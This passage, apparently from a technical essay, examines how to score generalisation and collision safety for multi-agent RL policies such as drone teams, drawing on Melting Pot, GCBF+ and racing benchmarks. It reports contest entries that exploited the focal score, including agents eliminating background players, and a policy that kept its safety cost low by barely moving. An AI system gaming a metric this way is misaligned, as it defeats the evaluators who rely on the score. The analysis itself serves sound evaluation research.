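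The scenarios also vary the mixture of agents. In *resident* mode the focal agents are the majority, like three of our drones flying with one stranger, and in *visitor* mode they are the minority. The 2021 release also has a *universalisation* mode, in which every player runs a copy of the same focal policy. This tests whether the agents have come to rely on a fixed division of labour. In a game about running chemical reactions, a learning algorithm called OPRE did well in training and in the other scenarios but badly in this mode.

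Fixed roles are a handicap in the other modes too, because the protocol draws each focal player independently from the trained population. If four drones had each learned a different role, four independent draws would include every role only 9% of the time ($4!/4^4$). Sampling this way suits a fleet whose members change, but would be too harsh a test for a team that always flies with the same four drones.

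A paper can report results on a benchmark without using its held-out scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024) reports results on four Melting Pot tasks, but it trains and evaluates its agents only on the original games and states that it leaves out the test scenarios, so its results measure in-distribution performance.

The source of the test scenarios can also favour one method over another. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested policies for a single racing drone on 40 unseen tracks. People designed nine, and the other 31 came from the same kind of generator that produced the training tracks for the researchers' own policy. Most of the test therefore measured performance on new seeds. When they trained the policy on uniformly random tracks instead, its score halved. The drop may be partly because these training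 tracks were worse and partly because they no longer resembled the test tracks.

### Choosing what to measure

Melting Pot's main result for a scenario is the *focal per-capita return*, the average expected return of the $m$ focal players:

$$\bar R(f, c) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}\big[R_i\big].$$

Here $f$ is the focal population and $R_i$ is the total reward of focal player $i$ over an episode. The background players' rewards don't count.

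Leaving the background players' returns out of the score affects the ranking. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents selfishly and others "prosocially", with rewards shared among the group. The prosocial agents got lower focal returns overall, but in the visitor-mode scenarios background players earned more on average alongside them than alongside selfish agents. A score based on the background return would therefore have favoured prosocial training. Leibo and colleagues propose the background return as a secondary measure, to detect harm that focal agents cause to others without suffering from it themselves.

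The formula also leaves out most of what a safety test needs. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, one of the games, sixteen players grow and eat berries worth one or two points each, and any player can fire a beam at another. A second hit within 50 steps removes the victim for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score. If the victim is a background player, those 10 points don't appear in the focal score, and the attackers may gain from having one fewer competitor. If the victim is a focal player, the loss is averaged with everyone else's berries. The score has no separate constraint that an agent can break. To use the protocol for drones, a tester would also have to record the violation indicator $V$ in every run and count collisions with background drones as violations.

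*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest in which teams competed on the focal return alone. The final evaluation had 23 teams and used 51 held-out scenarios from four substrates. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline, but teams with high focal returns often left the background players with poor ones. In one recorded episode, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then divided the territory between themselves. The contest was meant to reward cooperation, but the winning entry was a set of hand-written rules for each substrate, including a way to tell focal players from background players.

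### Putting scenarios on a common scale

A good result may be 5 points in one game and 500 in another, so a plain average would depend almost entirely on the second game. Melting Pot therefore rescales the scores in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an *exploiter*, an agent that trains directly on the test scenario for up to a billion steps. Because the scale depends on which agents are compared, adding a new algorithm can change the scores of all the others.

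Agapiou and colleagues list many scenarios in which these references failed. In three scenarios of a paintball game, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, because the background players were too strong for an untrained agent to learn anything against them. When this happens, the best algorithm under test sets the top of the scale, which makes the algorithms' scores look too high.

In one cooking scenario, the random agent did better than every trained agent. The background cooks were competent, and the random agent stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. The random agent was therefore the wrong choice for the bottom of the scale, and an agent could get the highest raw score by not taking part.

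In *Coins*, the random agent's return is so far below zero that every trained agent scores well relative to it, although none learned to cooperate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the random agent gets −200, mutually selfish agents get 0 and fully cooperative agents get 50. An agent that never cooperates then scores $200/250 = 0.8$.

The contest scored teams against fixed references, the best and worst baseline results from the 2022 report. A team's score therefore didn't depend on who else entered, and a score above 1 meant the team had beaten the best baseline.

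Rescaling can reverse the order of two policies when scores are averaged over several scenarios, because it changes how much a point in each scenario counts. It cannot do this with a single scenario. Suppose policy A scores 70 and 40 in two scenarios, and policy B scores 58 and 50. A has the higher raw average, 55 to 54. If the reference scores that map to 0 and 1 are 20 and 80 in the first scenario and 30 and 60 in the second, A's scores become 0.83 and 0.33, and B's become 0.63 and 0.67. B then has the higher average, 0.65 to 0.58. After rescaling, a point in the second scenario counts twice as much as a point in the first, only because the second scenario's references are half as far apart.

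### Five measures of the same results

Even with the scenarios and references fixed, there are several ways to express how well a policy generalises. Suppose policy A scores 95 on its training scenarios and 70 on the held-out ones, while policy B scores 60 and 58. Suppose also that the best possible policy trained for the held-out scenarios would score 80.

| Measure | Calculation | A | B | Better |
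|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | held-out result | 70 | 58 | A |
| Generalisation gap | training − held-out | 25 | 2 | B |
| Ratio | held-out ÷ training | 0.74 | 0.97 | B |
| Normalised score, references 20 and 80 | (held-out − 20) ÷ 60 | 0.83 | 0.63 | A |
| Normalised score, references 50 and 80 | (held-out − 50) ÷ 30 | 0.67 | 0.27 | A |
| Shortfall from a best response | 80 − held-out | 10 | 22 | A |

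A is the better choice for a user who will deploy the policy in scenarios like the held-out ones, because it achieves more there. B has the smaller gap only because it did poorly in training. Even a policy that achieves nothing in any scenario has a gap of zero. In Leibo and colleagues' cooking games, no algorithm beat the random agent even in training, so a small gap there would not have been an achievement.

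The gap is still useful for diagnosis. A might improve with more varied training scenarios, whereas B is weak everywhere.

The gap also mixes generalisation with difficulty. If the best possible training result is 100, then A falls short of the best by 5 in training and by 10 in the held-out scenarios. Its gap splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{95 - 70}_{\text{gap}} \;=\; \underbrace{(100 - 80)}_{\text{harder scenarios}} \;+\; \underbrace{(10 - 5)}_{\text{growth in shortfall}}.$$

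Only 5 of the 25 points reflect a loss relative to what was achievable. For B, the same calculation gives $2 = 20 - 18$, because B's shortfall fell from 40 in training to 22 in the test. The gap can be negative when the new scenarios are easier, as it was for the ADAPT team that caught more of its prey with more predators.

The ratio has the same weakness, and it also depends on where zero sits on the reward scale. Adding 100 points to every result raises A's ratio from 0.74 to 0.87 without changing the policies' behaviour. With negative rewards, the ratio can be misleading. In Grover and colleagues' experiments, the MADDPG speakers' reward fell from −11.66 with familiar listeners to −18.99 with new ones, but the resulting ratio of 1.63 looks like an improvement.

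The normalised score depends on the references, as the two rows in the table show. B's score looks respectable with a lower reference of 20, but if a trivial policy can already get 50, B has learned little that is useful.

The shortfall compares the policy with the best that any policy could do in the same scenario:

$$\Delta(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c) - J(\pi, c).$$

The scenario fixes the behaviour of the agents that are not under test, so the policy that reaches the maximum is a *best response* to them. Measuring the shortfall from this maximum removes the effect of difficulty. If a scenario is impossible, even the best response fails and the shortfall is zero. However, the maximum is unknown, and estimating it takes a separate training run for each scenario. Melting Pot's exploiters provide such estimates, but they sometimes learn badly, which makes the shortfall too small or even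 negative.

Green and colleagues say that reinforcement learning has no consensus on how to measure generalisation. They object to three common approaches. Measures that need an optimal solution are too expensive to compute for many tracks. A plain success rate ignores how well the agent did the task. Reward itself isn't comparable between tracks, because its scale changes from one to the next. Their alternative, the *Performance-Weighted Success Score*, is

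$$S_{pw} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{\tau \in T} \text{success}(\tau) \times \text{score}(\tau),$$

where $T$ is the set of test tracks. Success is 1 if the drone completes a lap without crashing and 0 otherwise, and the score is 1 divided by its fastest lap time in seconds. Their policy reached 0.1652, against 0.0222 for the best earlier method, which is where the paper's claim of a 7.4-fold improvement comes from.

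This measure doesn't fully solve the scale problem either. A success adds 0.34 on a short track that takes the drone 2.9 seconds and 0.19 on a longer one that takes 5.1 seconds, so short tracks count for more. Green and colleagues acknowledge that scores from different sets of tracks are not comparable. The product also lets speed make up for crashes. A drone that crashes on half the tracks but flies the others twice as fast gets the same score as one that always finishes.

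The earlier method's success rate of 2.4% is also hard to reconcile with its score of 0.0222. If every failed attempt counted as zero, that score would require laps of about 1.1 seconds, but the method's laps on three standard tracks took between 4.7 and 7.5 seconds. The success rate and the score must come from different runs or from different ways of averaging. The paper reports averaging scores over successful trials, which could explain the difference. Counting failures as zero would increase the new policy's advantage, so the ranking is not in doubt, but the factor of 7.4 depends on how the scores are averaged.

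### Combining scenarios

Suppose one policy scores 0.9 in four scenarios and 0.1 in the fifth, while another scores 0.7 in all five. The first has a higher mean (0.74 versus 0.70) but a lower worst-case score (0.1 versus 0.7).

A *tail average* is a compromise between the two. It takes the mean of only the worst results, such as the worst 40%:

| Results included | Uneven policy | Steady policy |
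|---|---|---|
| Worst one of five (worst case) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Worst two | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Worst three | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Worst four | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| All five (mean) | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The uneven policy scores higher only when all five results are counted. If the 0.1 comes from a room where the drones usually collide, most users would prefer the steady policy, and choosing by the mean would give them the wrong one.

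The worst-case score depends on a single scenario, which may be impossible for any policy, such as one in which a door closes too close to a moving drone. Adding scenarios can also lower the score but never raise it, so a policy tested on 500 scenarios will tend to look worse than one tested on 50. Using the largest shortfall from a best response, instead of the lowest raw result, avoids penalising policies for impossible scenarios but doesn't remove the effect of test set size. A tail average is less sensitive to one odd scenario, but someone still has to choose the size of the tail.

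Because outliers can dominate a mean, Trivedi and colleagues also compute the *interquartile mean*, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes comparisons between learning algorithms more stable, but it removes the worst results, which matter most for safety. With eight scenarios, it drops the two worst, so a policy that crashes in two of them can get the same score as one that never crashes.

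A plain mean implicitly weights each type of scenario by how many examples the designers included. If 40 test rooms have pillars and 10 have doorways, a policy that succeeds in every room with pillars and fails in every room with a doorway scores 80%. If the two types counted equally, it would score 50%.

The contest's top two teams did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others. Normalised scores could exceed 1, so a large win in one substrate could offset a failure in another. For example, a team that scores 2.0 in two substrates and 0.4 in the other two averages 1.2, and beats a team that scores 1.1 in all four. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked the entries separately in each substrate.

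### Curves instead of single numbers

When the scenarios differ along a measurable dimension, such as the number of agents, averaging over that dimension throws away the most useful part of the result. Suppose two policies trained with four drones get these success rates in larger teams:

| Number of drones | 4 (as trained) | 8 | 16 | 32 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 95% | 90% | 60% | 15% | 65% |
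| Second policy | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The two policies have equal means, but the first is much better for a fleet of eight and useless for a fleet of 32. Averaging discards this information, whereas a user who has the curve and knows how often each team size will occur can calculate the relevant average. The curve also shows how performance declines. A gradual decline gives some warning before the policy fails, but a policy that drops from 90% to 15% with two extra drones leaves little room for error.

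Larger teams may be harder for any policy, so the plot should include a second curve for policies trained separately at each team size. The distance between the two curves at 32 drones is an estimate of the generalisation shortfall at that size. Team size and density need separate curves.

Some kinds of novelty, such as braking power and the number of pillars, can be plotted on a horizontal axis. The policies of neighbouring agents have no natural order, so the best substitute for an axis is to report a separate result for each type of neighbour.

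### Scoring what happens after a change

If conditions change during an episode, the average score over the whole episode mostly describes the time before the change. For example, a team that scores 1 on each of the 250 steps before a gust of wind and 0 on each of the 50 steps after it still averages 0.83.

The remedy is to score a fixed window of $W$ steps that starts at the change, $t_c$:

$$S_{\text{post}} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_{t = t_c}^{t_c + W - 1} \frac{g_t}{g^*}.$$

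As before, $g_t$ is the task performance at time $t$ and $g^*$ is the level that a policy trained for the new conditions would reach.

The ranking can depend on the length of the window. Suppose one team drops to zero for 20 steps and then recovers to 0.9 of $g^*$, while another drops to 0.6 and stays there. The second team scores higher over 50 steps (0.60 to 0.54), but the first scores higher over 200 (0.81 to 0.60). They tie at 60 steps, which is 1.2 seconds for drones that act 50 times a second. The window should therefore match the usual time between changes during the intended use, or the tester should report scores for several windows.

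Violations in the window should be counted separately, because a team can keep up its task performance by taking more risks. Some violations may have been unavoidable from the moment of the change. In a simulator, a tester can check this by saving the exact state at $t_c$ and running a policy trained for the new conditions from that state. If that policy also collides, the collision was probably unavoidable, though the policy may not be good enough to avoid it. The time of the change should vary from run to run, because otherwise a network with memory could learn the timing during training.

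### Good results without good coordination

A score based on outcomes can also be high for the wrong reason. In *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown*, Jang and Kim (2026) looked for this problem in "adaptive" teams of language-model agents that answer questions together. In these teams, an algorithm uses a small training set to decide each agent's role and which other agents it sends messages to. Jang and Kim optimised teams on six datasets, from legal cases to university science, and tested each team on all six without further changes.

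They report that a team optimised for legal questions by a method called AgentDropout fell from 63.5% on its own dataset to an average of 55.78% on the other five. This generalisation gap is misleading because the datasets differ in difficulty. The five teams optimised for those other datasets averaged 56.3% on them, only half a percentage point more than the legal team. A team optimised for yes-or-no questions did fail to generalise. It averaged 11.7% on the other datasets, where the teams optimised for them averaged 54.5%.

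On science questions, the legal team got 41.8% right and actually beat the science specialists, who got 38.9%. So and colleagues argue that such success can be illusory, because each language model may be strong enough to answer alone while the teamwork breaks down. To test this they define two measures. *Role alignment* for agent $i$ is

$$\mathcal R_i = \cos(p_i, y_i) \times \Big(1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{j \ne i} \cos(y_i, y_j)\Big),$$

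where $p_i$ is the text that describes the agent's role, $y_i$ is its output, and the cosine measures how similar two texts are in meaning. The value is high when an agent's output fits its role and differs from what the others write. If the similarity to the role is 0.6 and the average similarity to the other outputs is 0.3, the result is 0.42. If all the agents write nearly the same thing, with a similarity of 0.9, it falls to 0.06. The other measure, *connection significance*, estimates how much each incoming message influenced an agent's output, and counts the message as positive or negative depending on whether another language model judges it useful.

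When the legal team moved to science questions, its role alignment fell to 22% of its earlier value. Its connection significance turned negative on four of the five new datasets, including the science questions, which means the messages influenced the agents but didn't help them. Across all six datasets, role alignment barely correlated with whether the final answer was correct.

These measures are weak evidence because a change of subject lowers role alignment by itself. A description of a legal role will resemble an answer about physics less than one about a court case, however well the agents cooperate. On one of the six datasets, every team had its lowest role alignment, including the team optimised for that dataset. A swap experiment supports the claim more directly. Giving the teams roles from other domains lowered their accuracy by between 8.6 and 18.6 percentage points, so the roles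 mattered. Giving them connections from other domains changed their accuracy by between −5.4 and +2.8 points, so it often made little difference which agents talked to each other.

Robots can also succeed without coordinating. In a large room, four drones that ignore one another may complete the swap safely most of the time because they seldom meet. Their collision rate there would then be a poor guide to their collision rate in small rooms. The tester could also log the smallest distance between drones in each run, or move one drone in the simulator and check whether its neighbours respond. These measurements can show whether a good outcome depended on easy scenarios, but they don't replace the outcome, since a team that coordinates well can still crash.

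### The case for one number and the case against

Leibo and colleagues built Melting Pot because research on multi-agent learning had no accepted way to compare algorithms like for like. They chose one primary measure to make results easy to interpret. A single score also limits selective reporting. Without one, B's developers in the earlier example could publish the gap, A's developers could publish the held-out score, and both could claim to have won. Anyone who deploys a system also has to pick one policy, and that choice implicitly weights the scenarios against one another.

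The main argument against a single score is that people optimise for it. The contest kept its test scenarios hidden and still produced a winner that had exploited the measure. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the entries in *Beyond the high score* and found that the leading ones owed much of their advantage to scenarios that did not call for cooperation. They used labels for what each scenario demands, such as following a convention or returning a favour, and estimated for each entry a *base chance* $\rho$ of doing well when a demand is absent and an ability $\theta_j$ to meet demand $j$ when it is present. The expected score in a scenario is the product

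$$\Lambda = \prod_{j=1}^{7} \big[(1 - \delta_j)\,\rho + \delta_j\,\theta_j\big],$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand $j$ and 0 if not.

An uncooperative entry can win. For example, suppose 80% of the scenarios have no demands and 20% have one. An entry with $\rho = 0.95$ and an ability of 0.5 has an expected score of $0.95^7 = 0.70$ in the first group and 0.37 in the second, for an average of 0.63. An entry with 0.9 for both $\rho$ and ability has an expected score of 0.48 in both groups, which is clearly lower even though it is far better at meeting the demand. In the real data, some low-scoring entries had significantly higher estimates for following conventions and for reciprocity than some high-scoring ones.

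The profiles also have limits. Tešić and colleagues left out several entries whose scores the labels predicted poorly. They also kept only demands that went with lower scores, and some of these occurred in few scenarios. A high base chance may reflect general competence at the games rather than a team's attempt to exploit the test. The organisers still recommended several measures of social welfare for future contests. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes the successor contest, which kept the zero-shot test but moved to agents built on language models.

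Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation*, likewise advise against relying on a single success-or-failure result for robots, and list collision risk and types of failure among the things to record. With many measures, it is easy to find one on which any given policy looks good, so the developers should name the main score before the test and publish the result for every scenario next to it. Others can then apply different weights or look for patterns that are not visible in the main score. Tešić and colleagues could do their reanalysis only because the contest had kept separate scores for each scenario.

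## How safety should count in the score

The main score for a team of drones has to cover collisions as well as arrivals. Its designers need a unit for counting collisions and a rule for combining the count with task results.

### Per agent or per team

Most studies of large teams report the per-agent safety rate, the share of agents that never collide during an episode. If 15 of 100 agents collide, the rate is 85%. The whole-team safety rate is the share of episodes in which no agent collides, and it matters more to an operator who must ground the fleet after any crash.

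Neither rate determines the other. With $N$ agents and a per-agent rate $s$, an average of $N(1-s)$ agents collide per episode. The team rate is lowest when the collisions are spread thinly, with one colliding agent in each affected episode. It is highest when they are concentrated, so that all $N$ agents collide in the same few episodes. Hence

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - N(1-s)\big) \;\le\; s_{\text{team}} \;\le\; s.$$

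With 256 agents, a per-agent rate of 98% means that about five agents collide in an average episode, but the team rate can be anything from 0 to 98%. Over 100 episodes, 512 agents collide. If five or six of them do so in every episode, the team rate is 0%. If all the collisions happen in ten episodes, it is 90%. GCBF+ achieved a success rate of over 98% with 256 agents, which is compatible with either case.

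For a given per-agent rate, the upper limit on the team rate stays the same as the team grows, but the lower limit falls. The constraint-manifold method HMM had a per-agent rate of 99.83% in one task with three agents, which puts the team rate between 99.49% and 99.83%. If the per-agent rate stayed the same with 21 agents, the team rate could be as low as 96.4%. Collisions could then affect up to one episode in 28, compared with at most one in 196 with three agents. If agents collide only with one another, each collision involves at least two of them, so the lower limit for 21 agents rises to 98.2%.

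Testers should measure the team rate by counting collision-free episodes directly, which takes no extra simulation. Estimating it as $s^N$, which gives 96.5% for the 21 agents and 0.6% for the 256, assumes that agents collide independently, and they don't. A collision between two drones adds two to the count at once, a crowded starting position endangers every drone in it, and one drone's evasive manoeuvre can cause its neighbours to collide. These effects concentrate collisions in fewer episodes and make the team rate higher than $s^N$. The team rate can also be lower than $s^N$. If a narrow doorway always forces exactly one of four drones into the frame, the per-agent rate is 75% and the team rate is zero, while the formula gives 32%.

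The team rate has another advantage in simulators that leave out the physics of a crash. Zhang and colleagues note that agents in their GCBF+ simulations keep moving after a collision. A real drone might fall and hit a third drone, or leave more room for the others. These consequences can change the per-agent rate, which includes later collisions in the episode, but not the team rate, which depends only on whether a first collision occurs.

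The per-agent rate is still better for comparing teams of different sizes, because a fleet of 1,000 drones will have more episodes with a collision than a fleet of ten even if each drone is equally safe. The per-agent rate also suits someone who owns one drone in shared airspace and wants to know the risk to that drone.

### Rates per episode, hour and distance

Both rates depend on how long an episode lasts. The GCBF+ tests run for 4,096 steps, about two minutes of simulated time, and stopping them after one minute could raise the safety rates but not lower them. Dividing collisions by flying time or distance corrects for the length of the test but creates other problems. Suppose three teams of four drones each complete 1,000 swaps with ten collisions. One team flies directly, one flies the same routes at half the speed, and one flies at full speed but takes routes twice as long.

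| | Direct | Slow | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and distance per drone and swap | 6 s, 6 m | 12 s, 6 m | 12 s, 12 m |
| Collisions per 1,000 swaps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Collisions per drone-hour | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Collisions per drone-kilometre | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The slow team and the detour team both look twice as safe per hour, and the detour team also looks twice as safe per kilometre. Yet each team has ten collisions in 1,000 swaps. For work that consists of separate jobs, collisions per completed job is therefore the most useful measure. For a continuous task such as patrolling a building, collisions per hour make more sense, because the customer wants hours of patrol. Even then, drones that hover for most of the hour lower the rate without flying more safely.

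Reports should also specify whether an hour means an hour of team operation or of one drone's flight, since the two differ by a factor of four here. A collision between two drones can be counted once as an event or once for each drone, which can change the count by another factor of two.

### Sum, product or threshold

The next decision is how to combine collisions with progress. Suppose three policies have the following results, where progress is the average share of the way to the goal and the collision-free rate is the share of episodes without a collision:

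| Policy | Progress | Collision-free rate | Equal-weight sum | Product | Limit of 2% collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.85 | Excluded |
| Y | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Z, which stands still | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The sum, taken as the average of the two results, ranks X first, although X collides fifteen times as often as Y. It also gives half the maximum score to a policy that never moves.

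Any weighted sum sets a price for collisions. If safety has weight $w$ and progress has weight $1-w$, the ranking is the same as for

$$\text{progress} - k \times \text{collision rate}, \qquad k = \frac{w}{1-w}.$$

An episode with a collision then subtracts as much from the score as $k$ complete flights add. With equal weights, $k = 1$, so a collision offsets only one complete flight. X scores $0.95 - 0.15k$, Y scores $0.75 - 0.01k$ and Z scores 0. X scores highest when $k$ is below about 1.4, Y between 1.4 and 75, and Z above 75.

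If a collision does more harm than 75 complete flights do good, drones that use policy Y should stay on the ground. So the score isn't necessarily at fault when Z wins because the penalty for a collision is high.

Like any single score, a benchmark with fixed weights limits selective reporting. It also makes the designers decide how many points to deduct for a collision, which they might otherwise avoid discussing. But the right penalty depends on the use. A crash between palm-sized drones in a netted laboratory breaks a few propellers, while the same crash above a crowd could injure someone. A fixed penalty can also lose its meaning when the unit of progress changes. If designers redefine progress so that the same flights earn half as many points, it takes twice as many flights to offset a collision.

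Collision penalties in training raise the same problem, but a developer can look for a good weight by trial and error. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulated worlds, InforMARL worked well with penalty weights between 1 and 10. A benchmark's designers can't test the score's weight this way, because that weight defines what counts as good. They can instead publish the range of weights over which each policy scores highest, as above. A user then only has to decide whether a collision counts for more than 1.4 flights and less than 75, which is easier than choosing an exact figure.

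A product multiplies each episode's progress by 1 if there was no collision and by 0 if there was one, then averages over the episodes. The table gives ranges because the exact result depends on how far the drones got in the episodes with a collision. Z now scores zero, as it should, but X still beats Y because the product fixes a low penalty for collisions. An episode with a crash scores zero, the same as one in which the drone never takes off, so a crash can lose only the progress made in that episode. A policy that makes a full flight half the time and crashes the other half scores 0.5, while one that stays on the ground scores 0.

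A safety threshold avoids deciding how much progress would offset a crash. The tester chooses a limit, excludes every policy above it and ranks the rest by progress. A limit of 2% excludes X but admits Y and Z, and Y makes far more progress than Z. The tester still has to justify the limit, because a team of agents that runs often can stay within it and still crash every day.

Thresholds have three drawbacks. A policy gets no credit for being safer than the limit requires, so one with progress of 0.76 and a collision rate of 2% would beat Y despite colliding twice as often. A policy just above the limit is excluded, even if it is almost identical to one just below. If the scenarios are hard enough, no policy passes. In GCBF+'s most crowded tests, even the safest method had a per-agent safety rate of little more than 80%, so a 2% limit would have left no policies to rank. Publishing every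 policy's collision rate next to its progress, even if the policy is excluded, reduces all three problems.

### Products in racing and driving benchmarks

The Performance-Weighted Success Score for drone racing multiplies success by speed, so a drone that crashes on its fifth lap gets the same score as one that hovers at the start. Green and colleagues point out that a single crash at racing speed often destroys the drone. Their training reward reflects this and, unlike the score, makes crashing worse than hovering. The reward deducts 4 points for a crash and gives at most 1 point for flying through a gate.

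The published results also suggest that a product can differ widely between policies that fail about equally often. A version of the policy that flies by camera succeeded in 60.8% of attempts and scored 0.052. A version with memory scored 0.143. Green and colleagues say that its laps were about as fast as those of their main policy, which succeeded in 69.8% of attempts and scored 0.165, so the version with memory probably succeeded in about 60%. It still scored 2.7 times as high as the camera version, presumably because it was faster. That difference matters for winning races, but it is a poor guide to the risk of a crash.

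Driving benchmarks have used products too. In the first versions of nuPlan and NAVSIM, two benchmarks based on recorded traffic, a scenario scored zero if the tested car was at fault in a collision with another road user. Otherwise, most of the score came from a weighted average of measures such as progress and comfort. The first public leaderboard for CARLA, a driving simulator, was more lenient. It multiplied the completed share of the route by a factor below one for every infraction, with the lowest factor for hitting a pedestrian.

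Graded factors distinguish minor infractions from serious ones, but they again let progress make up for a collision. With a factor of 0.5, a car that finishes the route after hitting someone scores 0.5, the same as a car that stops safely halfway. Designers who consider the first result much worse than the second need a factor close to zero, or a separate limit on such collisions.

### Safety by standing still

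Policy Z is an extreme case, but trained policies can come close to it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, trained policies for a single simulated racing car. On their hardest track, eight barricades stand in the racing line. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 40 seconds, and each step in contact with a barrier adds 1 to the episode's cost. They count an episode as a violation if its cost exceeds the budget of 25, or one second of contact, and as a catastrophe if it exceeds 100, or four seconds.

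Tetteh and Fleming compared their method with baselines including PPO-Lagrangian, the single-agent counterpart of MAPPO-Lagrangian. Their method uses a model trained on images and text to recognise danger before a collision, and raises the penalty in training accordingly. On held-out maps, both methods had violations in 18% of episodes, but PPO-Lagrangian had catastrophes in 2% and their method in 8%. PPO-Lagrangian's average reward was only 0.10, however, and Tetteh and Fleming conclude that it kept its safety cost low by hardly moving forward, which they call degenerate safety. A policy trained without any safety constraint earned a reward of 1.3 on the same track, but was in contact for 269 steps per episode.

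The comparison of catastrophe rates is weak in any case, because the baseline's 2% is a single catastrophe in 40 test episodes, 20 from each of two training runs.

The baseline learned to make almost no progress in training, and it behaved the same way on held-out maps. The study's results tables give its training reward as 0.7 in one set of runs and 0.1 in another. In the runs that Tetteh and Fleming tested on held-out maps, it earned 0.10 there, so its generalisation gap was about zero. The study instead compares this 0.10 with a training reward of about 40, which would mean that the baseline had lost almost all its skill on new maps. In the tables, 40 is roughly the training reward of the proposed method.

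The proposed method did no better there. Its average reward on the held-out maps was 0.07, even though Tetteh and Fleming describe it as the only method with substantial reward on them. Its high training reward may not reflect driving at all. During training, the method adds a bonus at every step for how well the camera image matches descriptions such as a car driving safely. The bonus is

$$0.1 \times \frac{\text{similarity} + 1}{2},$$

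where similarity runs from −1 to 1, and the method then reduces the bonus when the image model is unsure. Without that reduction, an image with a similarity of zero earns 0.05 per step, or 50 points over an episode, even if the car is parked. The versions without the reduction had training rewards of about 64, while methods without the bonus never exceeded 2 on any track. If the reported training rewards include the bonus, which seems likely, most of them would have come from the camera images and little from progress along the track.

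Neither policy shows much sign of racing on the new maps. If progress counts as zero and safety means avoiding catastrophes, an equal-weight sum of the two would still give the baseline about 0.49 and the proposed method about 0.46. A product would give both about zero. A limit of 5% catastrophes would admit only the baseline, which would then win despite making almost no progress. A safety threshold therefore also needs a minimum for progress.

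A simple check is to run a policy that does nothing through the same scenarios. If a trained policy is no safer than that and achieves no more, its safety rate is not evidence of skill. The check also shows when doing nothing is unsafe, such as when another company's drone flies into a hovering one. Overly cautious policies that still make some progress are harder to spot. In one drone task, HMM without its learned policy kept almost every agent safe, but fewer than half reached their goals.

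### Severity as well as frequency

A collision rate counts a light touch and a head-on crash equally. Suppose one policy collides in 1% of flights, approaching at 4 metres per second, and another collides in 3%, approaching at 0.4 metres per second. Impact energy grows with the square of the speed, so each of the first policy's collisions has 100 times the energy. Over many flights, its collisions release about 33 times as much energy in total.

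Tetteh and Fleming's results show that frequency and severity can also disagree in practice. They repeated their comparison in MetaDrive, a traffic simulator, on three maps of increasing difficulty:

| Map | Violations: baseline | Violations: new method | Catastrophes: baseline | Catastrophes: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 43% | 38% | 30% | 35% |
| Medium | 51% | 35% | 41% | 26% |
| Hard | 36% | 39% | 33% | 31% |

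On the medium map, the new method had fewer violations and fewer catastrophes. On the easy map it had fewer violations but more catastrophes, and on the hard map it had more violations but fewer catastrophes. The differences in catastrophes on the easy and hard maps are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, a paper could have presented the result on either of these maps as a success or a failure by reporting only one measure.

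The racing car's costs measure severity by how long contact lasts, which is a poor proxy for damage. A car that hits a barricade at full speed and bounces off may touch it for only a few steps, well below the 25 that count as a violation, while one that scrapes slowly along a wall for five seconds is counted as a catastrophe. Approach speed at contact would be a better measure for drones and cars. A simulator can record it without modelling what happens after the impact.

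Near misses also help to measure safety. The collision penalty that Zhang and colleagues used to train InforMARL starts when two agents are twice the minimum separation apart, and grows steadily until they touch. A tester could record the same penalty, which might clearly separate two policies that had no collisions in the test if one always kept a wide margin and the other repeatedly came within a centimetre of colliding.

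Scoring collisions by severity would require designers to decide how many light touches equal one serious crash, and with few crashes, a single fast one could determine the score. A tester can avoid both problems by leaving severity out of the main score and reporting it separately, for instance as the number of collisions below 1 m/s, between 1 and 3 m/s, and above 3 m/s. Users can then apply their own limits. A warehouse operator, for example, might accept an occasional touch at walking pace but no fast collisions.

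### Collisions that no policy could avoid

Some collisions say nothing about the policy under test, because no action could have prevented them. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, distinguish them from avoidable ones in simulated driving. Their method trains the surrounding traffic to make the tested car crash, while keeping most situations physically solvable. For two vehicles approaching head-on at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, with maximum braking rates $a_1$ and $a_2$, the shortest gap in which both can stop is

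$$d = \frac{v_1^2}{2a_1} + \frac{v_2^2}{2a_2}.$$

If the gap is smaller, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, so the method estimates how far the vehicles could move sideways in the remaining time. It classifies the situation as unsolvable only if moving sideways would not prevent the collision either. The two drones in the narrow corridor have no room to swerve, so the formula gives the braking distance of one metre.

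The formula assumes that both vehicles will brake, as HMM's constraint between agents does, so it can classify a collision with an uncooperative neighbour as avoidable when it isn't. For a test with unfamiliar neighbours, it would be fairer to base the calculation on what the neighbour actually does in that scenario.

A check like this can also excuse too much if testers apply it too late. Just before any crash, the collision is already unavoidable, often because of the policy's own speed, so a check applied only then would excuse every collision. Testers should apply it at the start of the scenario, or when the other vehicle begins the manoeuvre that causes the danger.

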